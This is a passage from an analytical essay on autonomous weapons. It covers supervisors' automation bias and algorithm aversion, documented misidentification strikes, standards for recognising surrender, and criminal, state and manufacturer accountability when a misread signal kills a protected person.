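That does not make the less reliable weapon safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weapon proposes 50 wrong attacks in every 1,000 and its wary supervisor stops 60 per cent of them, so 20 go ahead. An improved version proposes only 10 wrong attacks in every 1,000, but its supervisor has relaxed and stops 20 per cent of them, so eight go ahead. The whole improvement comes from the weapon, because its supervisor has become worse at stopping wrong attacks. An army that assumed the supervisor still stopped 60 per cent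 would expect only four wrong attacks to go ahead, half the true number.

Skill fades more slowly. According to an Army briefing after the 2003 war, Patriot officers had trained for 12 years to focus primarily on ballistic missiles, and some skills they needed for keeping track of everything in the air "have atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Pilots who rely on automation may lose skills in a similar way. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Investigators and commentators worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions, although a confusing flood of alarms also contributed to the crash.

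Some supervisors may never acquire the skill. Hawley writes that Patriot operators do not stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient. A recruit who starts on a drone that labels every vehicle may never learn to tell an army truck from a van without the label. Simulators help, but Hawley points out that it is hard to train for extreme situations, when it matters most that a skilled person can step in.

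His account is the main evidence that loss of attention and skill contributed to the Patriot accidents, though it gives stronger evidence for skill than for attention. The crew that shot down the Tornado were evidently watching their screen, since they responded within a minute. They seem to have lacked the information and training to question what it showed.

### When people reject the machine

People also distrust machines that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The Vincennes crew rejected correct information. In the West Point study, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds, and civilians did so in 45.1 per cent. By those figures, people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice.

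However, the figures are probably too high. They cover 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the total number of rounds with AI advice one would expect (about 524, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions). The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. Counting those rounds as rejections would greatly exaggerate aversion.

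Aversion would lead a supervisor on the loop to veto correct attacks. As with false alarms about surrender, a commander who loses lawful targets this way may press for fewer vetoes. Supervisors will then probably stop fewer wrong attacks too.

Training and design can improve people's judgement. Holbrook and colleagues describe "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they rely on a machine, for instance by requiring them to deliberate before they see its recommendation. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such methods reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. A supervisor with 20 seconds to veto an attack would have to use some of that time for the extra thinking. Explanations from the machine are a less certain remedy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to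 follow.

After 2003, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire Patriot, put incidents like the two accidents into its training, and taught crews how to query the system about its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. But in 2017 he wrote that training was not substantially longer than before, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates from before and after, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

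### From the laboratory to a weapon crew

The percentages from these experiments do not show how many wrong attacks an army's supervisors would stop. The most important difference is that doing nothing in the robot and aircraft experiments meant keeping one's own answer, which people gave before seeing the advice. A supervisor on the loop usually sees the weapon's answer first, and it stands unless the supervisor intervenes. A cadet who was too tired to reconsider would have counted as resisting bad advice, whereas an equally tired supervisor would let the attack go ahead. Real supervisors may therefore defer more often than the cadets' 8.3 per cent suggests.

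Errors should also be much rarer in a working weapon than in an experiment whose robot disagrees at random half the time. Rare errors give a supervisor less reason to check, and the experiments did not test the effect of that rarity. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that theirs also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. For example, a supervisor might overlook a child beside the target because the software has not marked the child.

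Fear may matter too. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, so as far as they knew, they could die if they held fire. Participants in an online experiment risk nothing by disagreeing with a robot. A drone supervisor several kilometres from the target is usually in less danger than the Patriot crew, though she may worry about the soldiers she is supporting.

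Military crews have other advantages. They should recognise military vehicles and aircraft better than the civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's study, who were almost guessing. They can also consult each other and learn from earlier mistakes, while Holbrook's participants could do neither. But crews also follow orders and routines. If an army teaches its crews to trust a weapon more than its accuracy justifies, a soldier may follow that instruction without any personal bias, and a test of individual volunteers would miss the problem. Patriot crews before 2003 were trained in roughly this way.

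Of the participants in these experiments, cadets are the most like a weapon crew, but most have never supervised a weapon in combat. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call for similar tests with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot training include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An army could use such surprises to measure how often its own supervisors overrule a weapon when it is wrong, by slipping false targets into long, otherwise routine exercises and counting the vetoes.

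## Do people read these signals better than machines?

The Patriot crews fired partly because a machine had given them wrong information, but soldiers also misread people when they rely only on their own eyes and radios. In a 2018 study for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, soldiers mistook civilians for fighters and aimed at them.

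On 15 May 2011, for example, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. A target profile might use much the same cues. The four were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, so the soldiers may have missed at least one child.

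People also misread signals designed for them. Near Basra in March 2003, two American pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were the panels that allied vehicles carried to prevent friendly fire. Their controller told them no friendly forces were near, so they decided the objects were rockets. They attacked and killed a British soldier.

The figure of one half is a share of the casualties. It doesn't measure how often soldiers misread the people they meet, because nobody counted the farmers whom soldiers looked at and correctly left alone.

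The human error rate also varies. CNA reports that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, although people controlled both. It attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that there were children in a group of vehicles, but this information never reached the ground troops deciding whether to attack. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more work into planning and learning what normal civilian life looked like in each place. The civilian casualties it caused fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions.

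### Kabul, Gaza City and Deir al-Balah

Three later cases are unusually well documented, though much of the detail comes from inquiries by the armed forces that did the shooting.

In August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Intelligence had warned of an attack involving such a car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water, which the people watching took for explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). An Air Force review found that the video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch. It partly blamed confirmation bias, the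 tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

In December 2023, three Israeli hostages who were no longer with their captors walked towards Israeli soldiers in the Shejaiya district of Gaza City. They had taken off their shirts, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. A soldier judged them a threat and opened fire, killing two of them. The third fled, wounded, into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered his men to hold fire and told the hostage to come out, but two soldiers did not hear the order over the noise of a tank and shot him. The day before, a drone had filmed signs on a nearby building reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages", but the army had suspected a trap.

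In April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen one after another in Deir al-Balah, killing seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its route with the army and put its logo on the cars' roofs. According to the army's inquiry, the logo did not show up on the drone's camera at night, and an operator mistook a bag for a rifle. The army had not passed the convoy's plan to the people operating the drone.

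A machine might have done better in only some of these cases. The soldiers could see the hostages' signal but didn't believe it, so software designed to detect a white cloth and empty hands could have prevented those deaths. The software would not have detected the charity's logo through the same camera. In Kabul, a weapon with a profile built from the same intelligence would probably have selected the same car, perhaps in the first hour rather than the eighth.

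### The idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, starts from cases like these in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a "highly idealized human", an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of his decisions.

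Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a person to recognise the game and a weapon to detect two armed people and a third one running. Heller accepts that a person would have the advantage if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing that revealed it was a game. But he thinks a soldier would very likely make a serious mistake if the boys were 15 and the soldier was a new recruit who had not slept for 36 hours, was terrified of dying and had just seen a friend killed.

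He supports this with psychological experiments. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole asked students to identify what men in pictures were holding. The students were more likely to report a gun when they were holding one than when they were holding a ball. Kevin Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a face and then, briefly, a man with an object. The cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. In another study, people often mistook fear for sadness and sadness for anger.

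Heller also borrows a scenario, similar to the Kabul strike, from a 2005 publication by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A commander hears that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof, finds one and destroys it without asking how many cars in the area look like that. Most of them do, and the one the commander destroys is carrying civilians.

The experiments are good evidence that people misread objects and faces in predictable directions. But we can't use them to estimate an error rate for combat, because the participants were safe. Heller acknowledges this limit and argues that real danger would make people worse at this, which seems right.

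Heller's evidence about machines is much weaker. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, note that two of his figures come from companies. One is 94.78 per cent accuracy at sorting photographs of consumer goods. The other, nearly 95 per cent accuracy at recognising certain guns, comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping centres. They accuse him of comparing a flawed human with an ideal machine, the same fault he finds in his opponents. The aerial tests support them for now, since a steeper camera angle alone halved the accuracy of action-recognition software.

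Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that his argument never depended on how good the machines are today. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given type of combat only if the state shows that the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as soldiers do. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but says that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to meet it, or may never do so. This position is much narrower and more defensible than "machines will be better".

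A state would still need to know how well its soldiers read these signals. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects that there is no clear benchmark because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller answers that armies have extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those figures are relevant to the risk to bystanders, but they don't measure how often soldiers misread signals. In 2010, an American sniper in Afghanistan accurately shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch with what looked like a weapon, but the man was a local farmer.

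Bo also doubts that anyone can separate human error from machine error, because people label a weapon's training data, and software increasingly suggests targets to people. That is a good reason to distrust any figure for the machine alone, but researchers can still compare the results of two systems that each include people and machines, as CNA did with drones and manned aircraft.

### A platoon leader's mistake

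Ramos (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which describes a mistaken order he gave while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. They had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

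Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the decision, never make it. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers decide which by weighing context, behaviour and social cues, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. In his view, more data and computing power won't overcome this difference, because combat is chaotic and full of deliberate deception.

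His own story is awkward for this argument, because he had elite soldiers, air support, good communications and human judgement at every step, and the judgement still failed. The story does support his more modest claim that a machine's second opinion would have helped, though supervisors sometimes defer to a machine when it is wrong. In his favour, an autonomous weapon given the same reports might well have fired too, and sooner.

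Ramos and Heller disagree less than their titles suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, and both doubt that the weapons are ready for close combat among civilians. They disagree about whether the weapons could ever be ready for it. If the kind of judgement Ramos describes makes a difference, soldiers should misread cases like the crouching child less often than software does, and a test with enough ambiguous cases should be able to detect that difference.

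### Three standards for one weapon

Even if an army had the figures, it would still have to decide how good a weapon must be at recognising surrender. Sparrow sets out three possible standards. The lowest is what soldiers actually achieve, including the careless ones and those who don't bother to check. The second is what we can reasonably expect of soldiers, meaning the results they would get if they made every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy had surrendered. The third is near perfection.

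The table applies them to a weapon that misses 80 of every 1,000 surrenders. All the numbers are invented.

| Standard | Misses it allows per 1,000 surrenders | Verdict on the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What soldiers actually achieve | 120 | Passes |
| What soldiers taking reasonable care would achieve | 50 | Fails |
| Near perfection | 1 | Fails |

Replacing the soldiers with this weapon would save 40 of every 1,000 people who surrender, but the weapon would kill 30 more per 1,000 than soldiers who took proper care.

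Sparrow says people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should favour the lowest standard, because a weapon that meets it reduces harm. This is true if the only alternative is soldiers performing as they do now. But if the army could cut its soldiers' misses from 120 to 50, that would save 70 people, and buying the weapon instead would look like a poor choice even on consequences alone. The improvement in Afghanistan after 2009 suggests that armies can sometimes do this, although it concerned civilians rather than surrendering fighters.

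The lowest standard is also perverse, because it is easiest to meet in an army with careless soldiers. In an army whose soldiers miss only 60 surrenders in 1,000, the same weapon would fail all three standards.

Sparrow thinks that people who believe we owe surrendering soldiers a duty, whatever the totals, should demand at least the second standard. Otherwise an army would owe a surrendering soldier less because it had sent a machine instead of a person. The case for requiring near perfection is that surrendered soldiers have a right to complete protection and that machines, unlike people, have no obvious limit on how well they can recognise things. Sparrow calls this case arguable and doesn't choose between the three standards. Heller's rule applies the lowest standard to one type of combat at a time.

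Even if a weapon recognised surrenders almost perfectly, this would be hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000, testers would need to see it recognise about 3,000 in a row, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The test surrenders would also have to resemble those in the next war.

All three standards count only missed surrenders, so a weapon that never attacked anyone would pass them all. An army would need a separate limit on false alarms.

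### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Even a weapon that missed surrender signals exactly as often as its army's soldiers might concentrate the deaths in a few units. Suppose 100 platoons of 30 men surrender and 2 per cent of the men, 60 in all, die because the other side misses the signal. If the mistakes come from individual soldiers who are tired or frightened at different moments, most platoons lose nobody or one man. But a fleet of drones whose software can't recognise raised arms under a rain poncho could cause the same 60 deaths by killing everyone in the only two platoons wearing ponchos.

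The second pattern seems worse in several ways. Nobody in those two platoons could have surrendered successfully. Other units that hear about it may decide to keep fighting. An enemy commander who found the flaw could also have his own men avoid ponchos, or make a rival militia wear them.

Repetition can also favour the machine. Consider 10,000 civilians who are each observed ten times in a month, with a 2 per cent chance of a fatal misreading each time. If the mistakes are random, each civilian has an 18 per cent chance of dying (1 − 0.98^10), so about 1,800 die. If the software always misreads the same 2 per cent and no one else, 200 die, but they might all be people who use crutches, or live in the same valley. An average error rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

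Real soldiers fall between the two patterns. They share briefings, rumours and fears, and in Kabul a whole chain of people held the same wrong belief about one car. But people in the same unit can also disagree. In Gaza City, a commander ordered his men to stop shooting, though too late and not loudly enough. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots noticed that the people running from the vehicles wore bright colours, as Afghan women often do, and broke off the attack.

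### Comparing them under the same conditions

No published study appears to have compared the mistakes that soldiers and software make when judging the same surrenders or the same civilians. In 2018, CNA urged states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. It argued that if autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the precautions that the law of war requires of attackers. Heller himself writes that there is no obvious way to compare how well people and machines recognise feigned surrender.

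The existing evidence can't show whether people read these signals better than machines. The aerial tests scored software on everyday actions and acted injuries, while the psychologists tested people on guns, tools and faces. Very few autonomous attacks are on record. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites two, the ones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, and nothing published about either suggests that the weapons were scanning for signals to hold fire.

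A basic comparison would not be difficult to run. Researchers would show soldiers and software the same drone footage for the same length of time, with surrendering fighters, active fighters and civilians in realistic proportions, and count both missed signals and false alarms. They would also need to record who was misread, to find out whether the software misread the same people every time.

That test would measure only how well people and machines read a video. It would miss what a patrol could learn by calling out to a man, or a drone by hovering near him. A second test could therefore be a staged exercise in which actors surrender to a patrol on some days and to an unarmed drone on others.

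Neither test could reproduce the fear of death, so the soldiers would probably do better than in combat. The software would probably do better too, since staged surrenders are easier to read than real ones. Researchers would have to guess whether the test conditions had helped the soldiers or the software more.

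## Who is accountable when a misread signal leads to an attack on a protected person?

Suppose a soldier comes out of a wood with his hands up and a supervised drone kills him. His family could seek a criminal conviction, compensation from the state that sent the drone, or damages from the manufacturer. They may also want to know who was to blame. These claims need different evidence, so the state could be responsible for the death even if every individual involved is acquitted.

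| Responsibility | Who can bear it | What a claimant or prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| State | The state whose forces used the weapon | Its forces carried out the attack, and the attack broke one of its legal obligations |
| Criminal | An individual | This person committed a forbidden act with the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | The weapon was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
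| Moral | Anyone involved | This person had a real choice and could have foreseen the result |

### States and manufacturers

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a war. A victim's family would not have to identify the operator or prove that anyone wanted to kill a surrendering man. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines theories under which a strike could count as the weapon's own act. If a court accepted one of these theories, the state might argue that none of its soldiers had attacked anybody. That would be a strange result, because soldiers chose the weapon, the place and the time, and nobody treats an explosion as the landmine's own act.

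Proving a breach is harder. Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, which the ICRC commentary quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls the foundation of the codified laws of war. But a state could say that it directed its drone against armed soldiers and that the software hit someone else. The family might have a stronger case under Article 57, on precautions, or Article 41, which protects a person whom the attacker should have recognised as surrendering.

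Few courts can hear such a claim. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. A proposed system of "war torts" would hold states responsible for serious violations even when no individual had committed a crime.

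A claim against the manufacturer would usually require proof of a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's 2024 product liability directive requires courts to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. It is unclear whether a court would apply the directive to a weapon used on a foreign battlefield. The manufacturer could also argue that the weapon had no defect, because the army never asked for one that could recognise surrender.

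American law gives arms manufacturers further protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because they arose from combat, so the relatives would probably have lost even if Aegis had misidentified the airliner.

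Suppliers of ordinary components are even further removed from the attack. Nvidia told The New York Times that the computer found in Russian drones was a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, according to Kramer. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers make it widely available. A claimant would struggle to show that targeting software loaded by someone else made a general-purpose computer defective.

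### Why intent is hard to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under a treaty called the Rome Statute. One of these crimes is killing or wounding a combatant who has surrendered. The prosecutor must prove that the accused killed or wounded the combatant, that the victim was hors de combat (out of the fight), and that the accused knew the facts that made him so. If the victim is a civilian, such as a farmer, the usual charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

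Unless the statute says otherwise, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She has knowledge of a fact if she is aware that it exists.

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) applies this test to a supervisor on the loop. A patrolling drone identifies an object as an enemy military vehicle and begins an attack. The supervisor could override the drone but does not, and the object turns out to be a civilian car. If she believed the drone's identification, she did not know that the car was civilian and did not intend to attack civilians, so greater trust in the weapon makes her harder to convict.

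Suppose she thinks there is a three in ten chance that the car is civilian and lets the attack continue. Many legal systems would call this recklessness, or *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting the risk. In the Bemba case in 2009, ICC judges read Article 30 as requiring something close to certainty, so her suspicion would not be enough to convict her. The court took the same view in the Katanga case, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

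The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict. In the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, it held that the crime of wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. The ICRC commentary on Additional Protocol I also counts recklessness as wilful. By that standard, the supervisor with the three-in-ten doubt could be guilty.

This broader test may not help the surrendering soldier. Under the Protocol, attacking a person "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat" is a grave breach, a violation serious enough to require prosecution. A supervisor who only suspects that the soldier is surrendering does not clearly have that knowledge. Criminal law may therefore protect the farmer more strongly than the soldier, whose status is often harder to judge.

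A supervisor who never doubted the label, although a careful person would have, would not be guilty under either test. This failure is negligence, and Coco suggests that legislators could make it a crime for people who operate autonomous weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional attacks. The lawyer Jens Ohlin has proposed a new offence of recklessly committing an international crime. Tim McFarland proposes extending "knowledge" to wilful blindness, in which someone realises that a fact is highly probable but avoids checking so that she can deny knowing it. Coco found no ICC case adopting this reading, and says that a wilfully blind supervisor might still lack the intent to attack civilians.

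The problem is similar if the target is lawful but the software has missed a child beside it. The ICC can convict someone for launching an attack that causes clearly excessive harm to civilians, but the official elements of this crime require the accused to have weighed the expected harm against the military advantage. A supervisor who did not know about the child probably did not do this.

Lawyers call her error a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, it prevents a conviction if it left her without the required state of mind. Her belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may conclude that a wildly unreasonable belief was not honestly held. The mistake must also concern a fact that matters to the crime, so she would still be guilty if she let the drone attack one civilian because she had confused him with another.

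### The Rendulic rule

In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German troops devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated. He wrongly believed that Soviet forces were pursuing them. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him over the destruction in Finnmark. It reasoned that, given how the situation appeared to him, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

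The tribunal cited little authority for judging him this way, but the principle that courts should consider only what a commander could reasonably have known at the time has become influential. Britain recorded a similar understanding when it joined Additional Protocol I, and applied it to anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack.

The word "reasonably" limits this protection. A supervisor who could have opened the live video with one click cannot rely only on the label she chose to read. But suppose the drone's camera clearly recorded a man's raised hands and the console could not show them. The rule protects the supervisor because she did not have that information, even though her army could have provided it by buying a different console. The rule gives much less protection to the officials who approved the console knowing what it left out.

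The Rendulic rule is stricter than the ICC's rule on mistakes, under which only the honesty of the belief matters. A supervisor who carelessly trusted a wrong label might therefore be acquitted at the ICC, but her state would still have broken its duty to take precautions.

### Commanders and subordinates

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty of a war crime without ordering it. The prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes because the commander failed to control those forces properly. The prosecutor must also show that the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them or report them for investigation.

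Command responsibility looks like a promising way to deal with autonomous weapons, because it is much easier to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than that the commander did know. But the doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and on the orthodox view a subordinate must be a human being, which rules out a drone because it is equipment.

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) examine how each part of this doctrine might apply to autonomous weapons in cyberspace. By Coco's account, they argue that a "crime" here can simply mean a forbidden act, even if nobody is morally to blame for it. They point out that commanders can already be guilty without knowing which subordinates committed the crime. Coco finds their argument appealing but says it has no support yet in practice or case law.

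A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with failing to control the human supervisors. This avoids treating the drone as a subordinate, but it requires the supervisors to have committed crimes. If they all honestly believed the weapon's labels, they probably did not. The commander may then escape conviction because the supervisors were too badly trained to notice the weapon's errors.

### One surrender, four versions

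Suppose a fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands. A drone has classified him as an armed enemy and announced an attack, which its supervisor has 20 seconds to veto. The drone kills him. Who is accountable for his death depends on what happened during those 20 seconds.

In the first version, the supervisor sees him surrender with 12 seconds left, understands what he is doing and lets the attack continue. She is plainly to blame, and the state is responsible for her conduct. Coco thinks an operator who deliberately exploits a machine's error could be guilty of a war crime. The main legal obstacle is that she did nothing, while the provisions on unlawful attacks describe positive acts, as Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*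 (2023) examines whether a failure to stop an attack can count as such an act.

Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The supervisor's job gives her such a duty. The Rome Statute has no equivalent general rule, so a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have an easier case if the supervisor had also launched the drone. Her commander could be guilty too, for instance if he learned what she had done and did not report it.

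In the second version, she sees only an icon labelled "enemy soldier, 0.91". She has made an honest mistake and is very unlikely to be guilty at the ICC. If live video was one click away and she had time to look, she may still deserve some blame, and a national law against negligence might apply. If the console offered only icons, the people who approved it are more to blame than she is, because they knew, or should have known, that she could not see a surrender. The state would struggle to argue that it had taken all feasible precautions.

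In the third version, jamming cuts the link before the man raises his hands. The supervisor cannot see him or stop the drone, so she is not answerable for his death. Responsibility may instead lie with whoever programmed the drone to carry on without a link or whoever launched it. If the link failed two seconds before impact, after a careful check of the target, perhaps nobody is to blame for his death. If the commander sent the drone to search for people for an hour in an area where he expected jamming, he knew that nobody would be able to respond to a surrender. He is morally responsible for taking that risk, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving that he knew about this soldier. Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) argues more generally that an autonomous process between a person's act and its result makes the result less foreseeable, so both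 intent and causation are hard to establish.

In the fourth version, the supervisor sends a stop order in time and the drone attacks anyway. She has done what she should, so the next step is to find out where the order failed. If it never arrived, the army may be at fault for relying on a link it knew was weak. If the receiver rejected a genuine order as a possible fake, the fault may lie in the design or in how a crew loaded the security codes. If the software accepted the order and still completed the attack, the manufacturer is the most obvious party to blame, though American law might protect it from a claim.

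The state might call this last failure an accident. International law excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, but not if it had assumed the risk of that event. If stop orders had already failed in exercises, the state would find it hard to call the failure unforeseen, and the commanders who kept using the drone would share the blame.

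### The responsibility gap

We normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible because that person can control it or at least predict what it will do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, there may be nobody with enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they cannot control what it does after it has learned from experience. The commander did not choose the particular target, and Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the commander as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow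 concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for each death.

A common reply is that whoever deploys a weapon known to be unreliable is responsible for the results. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground cannot escape blame by saying he did not choose which child it would bite. Blycha and colleagues find a similar principle in civil law, which requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. A deployer therefore cannot use an AI system's unpredictability as an excuse when that unpredictability is part of the known risk.

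The reply is strongest when the weapon's error rate is known and the army uses it on a large scale. Suppose a weapon fails to recognise 5 per cent of surrenders, and each error is independent of the others. If it encounters 20 surrendering soldiers, the chance that it misreads at least one is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). If it encounters 200 during a campaign, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. The commander can then be almost certain that at least one surrendering soldier will die, although he cannot know which.

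It is less clear that this would satisfy Article 30. A prosecutor could argue that the deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events" when an army fields the whole fleet. The defence would answer that the commander launched one drone at a time, that each was unlikely to kill anyone who was surrendering, and that he did not know the facts about the soldier who died. Each launch could carry a low risk even if the campaign as a whole was almost certain to kill someone unlawfully.

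Knowing that a weapon is unreliable also cannot be enough to make someone guilty, because soldiers are unreliable too. Every commander who sends infantry into a town can foresee that some may shoot the wrong person. Guilt depends on whether the commander took an unreasonable risk, given the alternatives. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armies have generally used autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, but that these constraints are loosening. Moving a weapon from the open sea to a village greatly changes the risk a commander takes, even if the software stays the same.

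In her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision if they were free and able to make it, had the relevant knowledge and could reasonably foresee its consequences. To make the deployer's responsibility explicit, she proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Commanders would study the weapon in trials and slowed-down simulations, then authorise specific future actions. After an incident, lawyers could compare the attack with the authorisation.

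This would make it harder for a commander to claim that he did not understand the weapon, but it would help less when nobody had discovered the fault. If a detector mistakes warm radiators for people and every reasonable test has missed the fault, the commander could not have foreseen the deaths. There may then be a real gap in accountability, although much narrower than the one Sparrow describes.

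Part of this accountability gap existed before autonomous weapons. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone. Many people had made honest mistakes or passed them on. Autonomous weapons can make cases where no one is punished more common, because a supervisor can trust the weapon in good faith and commanders can do the same with its test results.

### The moral crumple zone

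Institutions sometimes deal with a responsibility gap by blaming the nearest person, an operator who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

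A car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits this description in part. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak measures against complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

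Watching the road was her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her position was much like that of a supervisor on the loop, and she was the only person convicted, even though Uber had decided how the software would work and how to supervise the people monitoring it.

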